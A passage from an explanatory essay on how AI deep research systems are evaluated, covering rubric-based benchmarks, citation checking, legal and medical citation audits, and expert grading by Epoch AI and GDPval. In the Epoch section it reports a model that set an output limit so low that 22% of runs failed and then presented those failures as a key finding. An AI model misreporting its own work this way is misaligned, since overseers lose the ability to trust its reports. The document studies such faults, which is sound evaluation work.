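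Giving one criterion extra weight has little effect on the total score in a long rubric. With 39 criteria worth 3 points each and a deadline worth 5, a report that omitted only the deadline would score 96%. Anyone who thinks the deadline is essential needs a separate rule that no report can pass without it.

Zhong and colleagues give dangerous statements very large penalties. Penalties outside medicine typically range from −10 to −25 points, but a medical report loses at least 50 points for harmful clinical guidance and can lose 500 for a dangerous recommendation. The average medical rubric has 29 positive criteria, none worth more than 20 points, so a 500-point penalty will almost always exceed the points a report has earned. Zhong and colleagues also raise negative totals to zero, so a dangerous report gets the same score as a blank page, even though it would be much worse for a patient.

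They also publish an unweighted pass rate, which counts every avoided fault as a success. Anna's plausible answer would get 75% because it meets two of the three requirements and avoids the false rule, while a blank page would get 25% just for avoiding the false rule.

Graders also need a rule for criteria they can't assess. If the link to the IRS won't open, the software by Rao and Callison-Burch can leave out the citation criterion or give it zero. The plausible answer would score 5 out of 8 (62.5%) if the criterion is left out and 5 out of 10 (50%) if it gets zero.

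### People, users or Wikipedia

ResearchRubrics, which comes mainly from the data company Scale AI, relies on people throughout. Its 101 questions range from consumer research to history and came from user forums, question-and-answer sites and brainstorming. People wrote the criteria without a draft from a language model, because Sharma and colleagues worry that reviewers given a model's list will stick too closely to it. Their "experts" are people with a strong background in science or engineering who are skilled at designing tasks. They chose subjects they knew, but a question on history or business didn't necessarily go to a historian or an accountant.

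In November 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Research scored highest, at 67.7%, followed by OpenAI's system at 66.4% and Perplexity's at 56.6%. Gemini's score fell to 61.5% without half credit for partly met criteria, which implies that those criteria carried roughly an eighth of the total weight. Model judges agreed with people much more often on all-or-nothing verdicts, and *Dr.Credit* (2026), a paper on training deep research systems, uses those verdicts when it reports results on this benchmark. All three systems are at least a year old, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best systems can do now.

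Zhong and colleagues sampled 1,000 of users' requests to Perplexity's deep research system from September and October 2025, choosing ones where the user had given the previous answer a thumbs-down or otherwise seemed unhappy. A language model removed personal details and made the requests more specific and more demanding. For instance, it might expand a question about the pay of Google's chief executive to include Meta and Apple. After further filtering, 100 tasks remained.

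Twenty-six professionals, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, then wrote the rubrics with a model's help. A first draft usually took 45 to 60 minutes. A second expert reviewed the draft, and the team tested it on Perplexity's own system. If the system scored above 90%, the team treated the task as too easy or too leniently graded and sent it back to the first expert. This happened to about 45% of tasks. The finished rubrics have 3,934 criteria, about half of them on factual accuracy.

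Perplexity's system came first in the original test with 70.5%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with search tools (59.8%) and Gemini Deep Research (59.0%). Published scores have since risen, and in June 2026 Steel.dev's *DRACO* (2026), a page that tracks them, listed Claude Mythos 5 first with 86.4%. That score came from Anthropic's own test, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models, the judge that Zhong and colleagues used is no longer available, so nobody can now place a new system on the original scale.

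The change of judge matters a great deal. Perplexity's score fell from 70.5% to 50.4% when GPT-5.2 marked the same reports. Part of the ranking also changed, although Zhong and colleagues describe it as stable across three judges. The top was stable, but OpenAI's o3 system beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 5 points under the original judge and lost to it by 9 under Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rise from 70.5% to 86.4% therefore reflects an unknown mixture of better reports and a more lenient judge.

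*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses software to produce the criteria. The software starts from 48 Wikipedia articles, two in each of 24 fields, and follows links outward for three steps. Claude Opus 4.8 chooses which links to keep, 50 from the starting article and up to five from each article after that. Each test case uses ten of the 50 first-step articles, called research directions, and the articles reached from them. A full case has 10 + 50 + 250 = 310 links. Each link becomes a criterion that asks whether the report covers the relation between the two articles. The same model writes the question, which is all that the systems under test see. The result is 144 questions and 44,102 criteria, more than a panel of experts could practically write.

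Huang and colleagues don't simply count the criteria a report meets, because that would hide whether it touched on many directions or followed a few of them a long way. They calculate two scores, working back from the outermost articles. An article at the end of a chain gets 1 if the report covers its link and 0 if not. For any other article,

breadth = 0.6*x* + 0.4*b*

depth = 0.25*x* + 0.75*d* × (0.75 + 0.25*x*)

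where *x* is 1 if the report covers the link leading to the article and 0 if not, and *b* is the average breadth of the articles one step further out. For *d*, the software ranks those articles by depth and takes a weighted average in which each counts half as much as the one before. The last factor cuts the credit for distant facts by a quarter when the report skips the link that connects them to the topic.

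If a direction has two articles beyond it and a report covers the direction and one of those articles, the report gets 0.8 for breadth and 0.75 for depth. If it covers the one article but skips the direction, it gets 0.2 and about 0.38. A case's breadth score is the average over its ten directions, while its depth score uses the halving weights again. The overall score is the geometric mean, √(breadth × depth), which lowers the score when the two are unequal. A report with 80% for breadth and 20% for depth gets 40%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50%.

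Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score, 57.0%, with 53.1% for breadth and 61.9% for depth. Grok 4.5 came second with 51.0%.

| | ResearchRubrics | DRACO | DRBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 101, written by people | 100, adapted from user requests | 144, generated from Wikipedia |
| Who wrote the criteria | People skilled in task design | 26 professionals with a model's help | Claude Opus 4.8 |
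| Criteria | 2,593 | 3,934 | 44,102 |
| Average per question | 26 | 39 | 306 |
| Penalties for faults | Down to −5 | Down to −500 | None |
| Top score in the original test | 67.7% | 70.5% | 57.0% |

The top scores can't be compared across benchmarks, since a system can lose points in one for omitting something that another doesn't check. Criteria can also come from published reviews. Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* page describes 130 tasks with 9,287 criteria, each task derived from a real review article that the system isn't allowed to consult. The highest score there is 56.1%.

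### Mistakes in the list

Experts make mistakes even in their own fields. Active researchers supplied the 71 problems in a physics benchmark that Anthropic uses, but experts had to correct the wording of 31 because of missing details, ambiguity or typos. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a review that found invalid questions in widely used benchmarks at rates from 2% to 42%. Both findings concern questions, but rubric criteria probably contain errors too. In DRACO, the final reviewers sent back about 10% of the rubrics after a second expert had accepted them.

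A longer list is more likely to contain an error. If only 2% of criteria were wrong, a rubric with 39 of them would have a 55% chance of containing at least one wrong criterion (1 − 0.98³⁹). But each error would usually have a small effect. A wrong criterion of average weight lowers a report's score by about 3%, whereas a wrong answer key can give a correct answer a zero. This is an advantage over questions with a single answer, but it disappears if the wrong criterion is mandatory or carries a penalty of 500.

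Criteria also go out of date. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request for a company's latest proxy statement, which discloses executive pay. If the rubric lists the figures from the 2025 statement, a system that correctly finds the 2026 one will lose marks. Zhong and colleagues reply that their software can keep generating new tasks from new requests, but they concede that writing the rubrics still depends heavily on experts, so replacing outdated tasks would take a lot of expert work. Giving each criterion an as-of date would at least show which ones need checking.

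The 90% test in DRACO may introduce a subtler fault. If a rubric is found too easy, the expert who wrote it has to make the task harder or the rubric stricter. One way is to add details that the system missed, which may be true but not needed by a client. Nobody has measured how often that happened. Other professionals could help estimate it roughly by marking which criteria they would insist on, without being told which ones were added after the test.

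### What the question never asked for

In ResearchRubrics, 45% to 50% of all failures were failures to meet unstated expectations or to combine sources. Sharma and colleagues see this as a weakness of the systems, and often it must be. Anna, for example, couldn't have asked about a deadline she didn't know existed. But an unstated expectation may also be the taste of the expert who wrote the list. Another adviser might leave out the deadline and insist on a warning about state tax.

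Their main safeguard is separating mandatory criteria from optional ones. Most of the failures on unstated expectations involved optional criteria, so they conclude that the systems cover the basics and miss the refinements. That conclusion depends on the experts having classified the criteria correctly. For example, Anna's deadline would count as a refinement if it were given 3 points.

Zhong and colleagues instead address the problem by adding detail to the question. Their rewritten requests may name the user's profession, the form of the report and the sources to use, and a filter keeps only tasks on which several experts would probably agree about what makes a good answer. This is fairer to the systems but makes the test less like real use, and they acknowledge that they may have over-specified the tasks.

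A better safeguard might be to have two experts write separate lists for the same question and require only the items that appear on both. Gupta and colleagues checked their answer keys in a similar way. In ResearchRubrics and DRACO, however, the second expert starts from the first one's draft and may anchor on it.

DRBench Pro's questions reveal the least about what its lists require. Huang and colleagues checked 24 questions against the titles of the 7,385 articles behind their criteria and found that the questions revealed only eight. They consider this a success, since naming the articles in a question would give away the answers. But it also means a system must guess which of many reasonable facts Claude Opus 4.8 happened to select.

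Those facts may not be the ones a professional needs. Of the two starting articles for crime and law, one is about the Guildford Four and Maguire Seven and the other is about the Lindbergh kidnapping. A historian might want a report on either, but few clients would ask a lawyer about them. About 80% of the criteria concern links at the third step, far from the topic.

The scoring formula limits the damage for breadth because, in a full case, the ten links at the first step carry 60% of the breadth score and the 250 at the third step carry only 16%. But for depth, the three directions that a report covers best carry 88% of the weight, whichever three they are, so a report can earn most of its depth score on the directions that matter least to the reader.

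Huang and colleagues have some evidence that the overall score still tracks quality. Three experts rated 72 reports on a scale from 1 to 10, and the score ranked the reports in much the same order as the experts did, with an average rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean identical order). A simple count of criteria reached only 0.60. Huang and colleagues also reviewed all 144 questions by hand and judged every one worth researching. These results support the formula, but they don't show that the facts on the list were the right ones for someone making a decision.

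Scores depended heavily on which model wrote the list of what a good report should cover. When Huang and colleagues rebuilt ten cases with Kimi K2.6 in place of Claude Opus 4.8, the average score of Claude Opus 5 fell from 56.8% to 40.2%, and its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. Three other models also lost between 12 and 18 points, so the new lists were probably harder overall. Ten cases are too few to say whether Claude Opus 5 had an advantage on criteria that another Claude model wrote.

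### What the report adds

A list of required contents doesn't penalize what an answer adds to them. If an answer to Anna includes all three required points but also adds a made-up form that she must file before closing, it still scores 100% unless the rubric has a criterion for that mistake. Experts can write penalties for the errors they expect, but they can't foresee every error that a system might make in a report of several thousand words.

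DRACO's protection against false statements is uneven. It has 415 negative criteria, but the average task has only 0.4 of them under factual accuracy, against 20.1 positive ones. The positive criteria catch a wrong figure if the rubric lists that figure. A false statement about anything else usually won't lower the score unless the rubric has a general criterion against unsupported claims. To apply that criterion, the judge must work out which of the report's many claims lack support, and a list of expected contents is little help with that.

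Longer reports also have more chances to include items on the list. Sharma and colleagues found a modest correlation between length and score, roughly 0.24 to 0.28, for Gemini's and OpenAI's systems. They think longer reports score better mostly because they contain more of the required information, but accept that only an experiment that varied length while holding content constant could rule out a bias toward long text.

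Huang and colleagues ran a partial test by asking seven models for reports of about 1,200 words on 24 of their questions. Qwen3.8 Max, which had been writing nearly twice as much, lost about 6 points, while Gemma 4 31B wrote more than before and gained 2. The content changed along with the length, so this test can't separate the two explanations either. But longer reports don't always score higher. In the main test, Grok 4.5 averaged about 1,700 words and beat Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, which averaged about 9,000.

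DRBench Pro has no penalties, so a report could include any number of false statements alongside the facts on the list and keep its score. Huang and colleagues built the benchmark to find omissions, and they consider it necessary to check individual statements too.

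## Third view: check each claim against its source

If a report tells Anna to file a form that doesn't exist, a grader who asks for the source will find the mistake, even if no expert foresaw it. The third view makes asking for sources the main test of an answer. Few people who read a deep research report can judge tax law or oncology, but most can open a link and read a paragraph. They can rely on an answer only as far as they can check its evidence. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) therefore argues that every key claim should link to specific evidence. A log of the pages a system visited isn't enough, because it doesn't show which page supports which sentence.

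Checking sources also works on questions that have no answer key. For *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) collected 12,553 unsolved biomedical research questions and checked the citations that AI systems gave when they tried to answer them. One system wrote that mRNA vaccines remained about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19. That figure was roughly right, but the index number the system cited belongs to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine.

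### True, supported and settled

A grader who calls that citation wrong has answered only one of three questions: whether the claim is true, whether the cited source supports it, and whether that source is fit to settle the matter. Peng and Feng (2026) draw a similar distinction in *When fluency outpaces provenance* for health information, where a study may support a claim but be out of date or concern a different group of patients.

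Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, give the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure gives 30 days in an ordinary civil case, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives 60 when a federal agency is a party. The table adds some other possible answers to Taranukhin and Shwartz's.

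| Answer | Cited source | True? | Does the source support it? | Is the source fit to settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | Rule 4(a)(1)(B) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 60 days | A blog post that gives the 60-day rule | Yes | Yes | No, it has no legal authority |
| 60 days | Rule 4(a)(1)(A) | Yes | No | No, it covers other cases |
| 30 days | Rule 4(a)(1)(A) | No | Only for other cases | No, it covers other cases |
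| 30 days | Rule 4(a)(1)(B) | No | No | Yes |

Taranukhin and Shwartz give the example of the 30-day answer that cites the 30-day rule. The rule is real and on topic, so the answer would pass a quick check, but a person who believed it on day 40 would give up an appeal that was still open. To judge whether a source is fit, Taranukhin and Shwartz ask whether it applies in the right jurisdiction, is current on the date in question and has the legal standing the answer gives it. For example, a judge's dissent is a real source but doesn't have the force of law.

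### From a report to a percentage

*FActScore* (2023) gave claim checking a form that later methods still largely follow. For a deep research report, the grader takes four steps:

1. Split the text into claims. "Both dates qualify, and you can exclude up to $250,000" becomes two claims. *FActScore* uses the term "atomic facts" for pieces this small.
2. Find the cited passage. Software matches each claim with its link and retrieves the page.
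3. Decide whether the passage supports the claim. A person or an LLM judge compares the names, numbers and dates.
4. Count.

*FActScore* checks the facts in a text against a chosen body of reference text and calculates the share that are supported. Deep research reports come with their own citations, so graders now usually use two measures. Citation recall is the share of claims that their cited sources support. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes it as the standard measure of citation quality. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a factual claim that needs a source but has none counts as zero for recall. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim beside them.

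Suppose a report makes ten claims that need a source. Eight have one link each, two have none, and six of the eight links support their claims.

| Version of the report | Supported claims | Supporting links | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 6 of 10 | 6 of 8 | 60% | 75% |
| Without the two bad links | 6 of 10 | 6 of 6 | 60% | 100% |
| With a useless second link on each supported claim | 6 of 10 | 6 of 14 | 60% | 43% |
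| Without the four unsupported claims | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 100% | 100% |

A system loses precision when it adds links that don't support its claims, and it loses recall when it makes claims it can't support. But it can get full marks on both by making fewer claims.

Two graders who use the same terms may still count differently. *DEEPRUBRIC* accepts a link for precision if the page supports some of the claim's key points, which is a looser test than requiring support for all of them. Graders also have to decide which sentences a link covers. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies a link at the end of a passage to all the unlinked sentences before it. A sentence that the model wrote from memory then counts against the next link. This is a strict way to score links, but it probably matches how people read.

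### Writing the evidence down in advance

The author of a test question can also specify which evidence would verify the answer. A complete evidence specification has five parts. For the claim that August 2027 is the last month in which Anna can close, they might be:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | IRS Publication 523 |
| Version or date | The edition in force when the author wrote the question, and the day the author read it |
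| Passage | The residence requirement: 24 months in the five years before the sale |
| Inference | A closing on August 31, 2027 leaves 24 months of residence in the window, and a closing a month later leaves 23 |
| Archived copy | The page as the author saved it that day |

Anna's deadline has to be inferred, because no IRS page states it. A grader who searched Publication 523 for "August 2027" would find nothing and might mark a correct answer as unsupported. Taranukhin and Shwartz separate direct support, where the source states the claim, from inferential support, where the claim follows from the source by a stated step.

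The cited passage matters because a long document can be on topic without supporting the claim. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, found that language models nearly always notice a citation to the wrong court case but often miss one to the wrong page of the right case. For legal questions, Taranukhin and Shwartz would also check the jurisdiction, the stage of the case and the standing of the source.

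### Evidence that nobody opened

*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) examines why AI systems give outdated answers even when their searches return current evidence. Its test uses 225 facts that changed after the models' training ended, such as a footballer's club, a company's quarterly revenue or a warning on a drug label. Each fact has an old value and a new one, so an outdated answer is easy to recognize.

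In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, was told that the date was August 8, 2026, and asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Luna ran one search, received 18 results, opened none and answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's website. The answer was wrong because Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss on March 1.

With its normal web search, Luna searched every time but opened no page in 53.6% of sessions. Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six configurations of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the same saved list of ten search results for each fact. The page with the correct answer was always on the list. The share of sessions in which a model opened nothing ranged from 2.6% to 76.0%. Across all seven configurations, errors were more common in those sessions:

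| | Opened no page | Opened a page but didn't cite it | Cited a page it had opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated answer | 6.4% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Citation that contradicts the answer | 6.4% | 1.6% | 2.3% |

These figures alone don't show that skipping the page caused the errors. The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, opened pages least often and also had the most contradictory citations, so part of the gap may be due to weaker models making more errors. gpt-oss-120b almost always opened a page, yet its rate of contradictory citations was 3.6%, twice GLM-5.3-Flash's 1.8%.

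An experiment with sports transfers is better evidence. When Gemma 4 31B had to find the page in the search results, it endorsed the old club in 14 of 50 cases, all without opening a page. It made no such errors when the researchers put the page in its prompt. Qwen3-8B still endorsed the old club in 8 of 49 cases with the page in its prompt, down from 16. Measurements inside three of the models showed that in the failed cases, the page raised the new club's score but didn't lower the old one's enough. This may explain the errors, but Walters and colleagues didn't test that explanation by intervening in the models.

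On the questions that asked for a source, 27 of the 33 citations for outdated answers contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of 694 for current answers. A grader who checked the citations would therefore have caught about four-fifths of these outdated answers without an answer key. The grader would probably have missed the PayPal error, because the old article supported the claim. The test favors citation checking, though, because each of these facts had a current page that contradicted the old value.

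Walters and colleagues had more than 30,000 replies to grade and used three tiers:

1. Code decides whatever it can by exact matching. It compares the answer with the known values and checks that any quotation appears word for word in the archived page.
2. An LLM marker, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, takes cases that the code can't decide. It reads the archived page without seeing the reply and must back each finding with a quotation, which code then verifies. It can only pass a citation, never fail one.
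3. A person decides the rest. Only a person can assign a failing grade that requires judgment, and a person reads every citation before it counts as contradictory.

The marker could take over a type of check only after it had agreed with human labels on at least 90% of the cases and passed nothing that a person had failed. For citation support, it agreed on 30 of 31 cases.

To test their own consistency, the researchers regraded 31 cases without seeing the original labels and matched 28 of them (kappa 0.848). In a second check they matched 96 of 103 (kappa 0.865). A person who reviewed 194 of the marker's passes agreed with 181. If some of the other 13 were faults that the marker missed, the published error rates are slightly too low. The design makes false accusations unlikely but gives less protection against undeserved passes. The required answer format probably also lowered the rates,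 since adding it made Luna less likely to endorse false claims in a test without search.

### When the sources disagree

An outdated page is one of several kinds of source that can support a wrong answer. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains questions for which web searches return conflicting or unhelpful pages. Each question comes with pages that justify the reference answer, the year the answer last changed and a date for the next review. These entries provide much of an evidence specification, including a reminder that it will go out of date.

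The hardest set has 111 questions that several older models failed in 10 to 15 attempts. GPT-5 with search answered 43.2% of them correctly. On a larger set of 254 questions, adding search results to the prompt cut DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 22.4% to 11.0%. But finding the right page was only part of the problem, because GPT-4.1 got only 48.0% right even when given just a page that contained or implied the answer.

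Five researchers who could search freely also scored poorly, averaging 38.8% on a sample of 50 questions, with a best score of 64.0%. When they also received five pages, one with the correct answer and four with conflicting or misleading information, the average rose to 50.4%. Pham and colleagues chose questions that defeat models, and all these models are now more than a year old, so the scores don't show how often ordinary searches go wrong today.

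They do show why support and truth need separate checks. A system that accurately reports one of the four misleading pages has perfect citation precision. Pham and colleagues avoid this problem by marking the answer against a reference answer, as the first view recommends. Without a reference answer, a grader would have to search for contrary evidence and decide which source prevails, which takes far more work than opening a link.

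### What audits have found

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, applied the distinction between truth and support to legal research tools that their makers had advertised as avoiding invented citations. The Stanford-led team put 202 preregistered questions to three products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false, or if it was true but cited a source that didn't support it, and they counted a true answer without a source as incomplete. The products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. In one answer, Lexis+ AI presented a rule about car searches as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. A second grader independently marked 48 of the responses, and agreement with the first labels had a kappa of 0.77.

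Those rates are out of date. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the study predates both Lexis Protégé and the newer Westlaw CoCounsel. In Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a study of legal research, lawyers and law librarians scored answers from July 2025 by three other legal products and ChatGPT to 200 questions. ChatGPT's accuracy was 80%, the same as the legal products' average, but the legal products scored 6 points higher on the quality of their sources. An accuracy score alone would not have shown that difference. Neither LexisNexis nor Westlaw took part, so the study can't show whether their tools improved.

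Court records show that false citations still reach judges. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters in which AI hallucinations came up, 1,264 of them from 2026. The tracker counts only discovered cases, so it doesn't give an error rate, and the count may rise because more people use AI or because courts look harder.

In medicine, Jeong found that AI agents rarely invent papers, since only 0.7% of 4,863 citations couldn't be traced to a real one. But an LLM judge working from titles and abstracts rated 15.9% of the real papers as not supporting the claim. A different judge gave 10.6%, and people without medical expertise flagged fewer in a small check. Two studies of GPT-5 in orthopedics report worse results. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* found that a third of its references on an exam for trainees were invented or misrepresented, even though its answers were about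 as accurate as those of senior trainees. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that only 49% of citations had fully correct bibliographic details.

For general web research, Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on questions from two existing benchmarks. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the facts in the sentence citing it only 39% to 77% of the time. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites higher figures from a 2025 benchmark, 78% for OpenAI's deep research system and 94% for Claude with search.

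| Source | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | The linked page supports the facts in the sentence | 39–77% |
| 2025 benchmark | The linked page supports the claim | 78–94% |
| Jeong, lenient count | The abstract supports the claim at least partly | 84% |
| Jeong, strict count | The abstract fully supports the claim | 37% |
| *Accuracy Is Not Enough* | The reference is real and not misrepresented | About 67% |
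| *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* | The bibliographic details are correct | 49% |

Jeong's two counts use the same citations and the same judge. They differ only in how they treat "partial support", a class that held 46.7% of the citations. (Elsewhere Jeong gives 28.1% for this class, which doesn't match the breakdown.) A published rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rule for partial support. Walters and colleagues report much lower error rates, partly because they fail a citation only if the page contradicts the answer, not if the page doesn't address the point.

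Onweller and colleagues also found that longer research made the citations worse. As they raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. A decline is plausible, because a model with more pages to combine has more chances to mix them up, but its size is uncertain. At a limit of ten calls, Claude's percentages could have come from as few as 39 citations. In the main test, the rates at which models produced a cited report are consistent with 30 questions per model but not with the full 130. The judge also received only the first 5,000 characters of each page when judging relevance. If the same limit applied when it checked facts, it would have marked claims as unsupported when their support came further down the page.

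### Supported but false, or true but incomplete

Critics object that a source can support a false claim, as the PayPal answer shows. Supporters can reply that a grader should also ask whether the source is fit to settle the claim, and would then notice the article's date. Taranukhin and Shwartz tried this on 18 short legal answers that they wrote themselves. Real, relevant citations often passed the simple checks but failed the stricter ones. The researchers designed the answers to produce this gap, so the trial shows that graders can apply the labels but doesn't measure how often real systems fail. The stricter checks also require more of graders, who would need either legal training or a reference answer to know that Rule 4(a)(1)(B) overrides the rule in the answer.

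Omissions are a harder problem, because an answer that leaves out Anna's deadline can still have perfect precision and recall. *FActScore* acknowledges that its measure ignores what a text leaves out. Magesh and colleagues' results show how misleading a measure that ignores omissions can be. Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI, but it gave accurate, sourced answers to only about 20% of the questions, against 65% for Lexis+ AI. Most of its other answers were refusals or lacked a source. Checking claims against sources can't detect omissions, so supporters of this method also need an expert's list of what an answer must contain.

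### Split sentences and locked pages

Splitting an answer into claims can change its meaning. "You have 30 days to appeal" is false for the person who lost to Veterans Affairs, but it would be correct if the next sentence limited it to private opponents. A grader who sees the sentences separately may mark the first one wrong. Splitting can also hide an error, because two claims may each have good support while the "therefore" between them has none. The splitting software can also have bugs. In Jeong's audit, one bug left about 11% of the extracts as bare references with no claim, and the judge marked them as unsupported by default. Jeong found the bug and judged them again. Graders can reduce these errors by rewriting each claim so that it stands alone and by keeping the whole answer in view, but then someone has to check the rewriting.

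A simple count also treats all claims as equal, so an answer with nine harmless facts and one wrong deadline scores 90%. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists this equal weighting among *FActScore*'s assumptions, along with the assumptions that no one would dispute whether a claim is supported and that sources don't conflict. Taranukhin and Shwartz would check only claims that could change what a person does, and give more weight to the riskier ones. This is sensible, but choosing the weights still requires the expert judgment that claim checking was supposed to reduce.

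Onweller and colleagues count a page behind a paywall as a failed link, even if it supports the claim. This hardly matters on the open web, where GPT-5.4 had only one failed link in 2,159 checks, but it matters more in law. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, warn that AI checkers and people without subscriptions to commercial legal databases are both at a disadvantage. A fairer grader would record "could not check" separately from "unsupported", though a client without a subscription still couldn't verify the answer.

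Pages also change after a system has read them. A grader can check an archived copy instead, but only if somebody saved one before the page changed. Walters and colleagues planned their archive in advance and still had copies of only about four of the ten pages listed for each fact.

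## Fourth view: have a qualified person judge the whole answer

Suppose a system gives Anna a ten-page memo. It says that both closing dates qualify, states the August 2027 deadline, and links every claim to an IRS page that supports it. The memo would get full marks on a rubric with those items and would pass a check of its sources. But a careful tax adviser would not send it to a client, because the deadline is in a footnote on page nine and the first page says there is no hurry.

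On the fourth view, a test should record the adviser's refusal. Professional work is correct if a competent practitioner would rely on it, and no list of criteria fully captures what that takes. An expert could add a criterion that the deadline appear on the first page, but would probably think of it only after seeing a memo that hid it. The harm a fault does also depends on the rest of the text. The footnote would do little harm if the first page told Anna to close by next summer, but a grader who marks each criterion separately can't take that into account.

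In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) classified errors using feedback from practicing scientists, who asked 188 questions in their own research areas and judged the answers. One comment was that an answer was accurate but incomplete, the same problem as with the agent that left out Anna's deadline. The researchers argue that specialists apply unwritten criteria, catch errors that only deep knowledge reveals, and can tell whether an answer would help their work. They also sorted the questions into 11 types with different patterns of error, so a grader might need to look for different faults in each type.

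A classification like this can help people write better rubrics, but the study is qualitative, so it is a better guide to the kinds of error that occur than to their frequency.

### Epoch AI tests its own job

A qualified person can mark an answer against a professional standard by asking whether it would be acceptable from a colleague. They can also compare it with another answer, without knowing who wrote either, and say which is better. The results can differ because a comparison doesn't show whether either answer meets the standard, and a bad answer can win if the other is worse.

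Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a professional standard. Its *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed choosing tasks that people regularly do at work and repeatedly checking how well AI does them. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported on a larger version of this exercise. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

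Epoch still used a rubric, but it described what Epoch expects of employees, and a model had to meet every item before Epoch would hand over the task. The two top-scoring models met 65% of the items on average. Hong and colleagues call that a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work if a person had submitted it.

One of the faults shows why they wanted people to judge the work. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The 22% figure was accurate, so checking it against the experiment's log would not have exposed the mistake. A rubric would have caught it only if its author had thought to ask why runs failed.

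The November round included newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Graders at Epoch marked the work by hand. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings, all weaknesses that short-answer questions rarely test. Two Claude models did match a contractor, a lower standard, at analyzing a data center.

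AI failed every task partly because of how Epoch chooses tasks. Before the October report, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, models will always seem unable to do the remaining ones, so the result doesn't measure how much of Epoch's work AI could take over.

The 17-point gap is more informative, but it is probably based on few tasks. If November's round also had 11 tasks, and the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 17 points, as large as the gap.

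### GDPval and the win rate

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test and uses blind comparison. Professionals in 44 occupations, with at least four years of experience and an average of 14, turned real work into tasks. Each task included a request, any files it needed, and the professional's own finished work. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

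The result is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the expert preferred the model's work to the professional's. It depends on what happens to ties. Suppose a model wins 30 of 100 comparisons, ties 18 and loses 52:

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Model's score | Professional's score by the same rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count wins only | 30 / 100 | 30% | 52% |
| Count a tie as a success | (30 + 18) / 100 | 48% | 70% |
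| Count a tie as half a win | (30 + 9) / 100 | 39% | 61% |
| Leave ties out | 30 / 82 | 37% | 63% |

The second row makes the models look closer to parity than they were, because GDPval's headline figure counts ties as successes for the model but not for the professional. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons, so the experts preferred the professional's work in the other 52.4%. Patwardhan and colleagues also write that models matched or beat professionals in "just over half the tasks", which doesn't fit that figure. All seven models are now more than a year old.

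A win rate counts a dull memo and a dangerous one as the same loss, whereas an expert marking against a standard would separate them. When other experts reviewed the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were for bad or catastrophic work, including about 3% for catastrophic work, such as a wrong diagnosis. In another 23%, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better and should have won.

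To measure agreement between experts, Patwardhan and colleagues give each verdict a number, *H*: 1 if the expert prefers the model's work, 0 if the expert prefers the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two experts who judge the same work,

agreement = 1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

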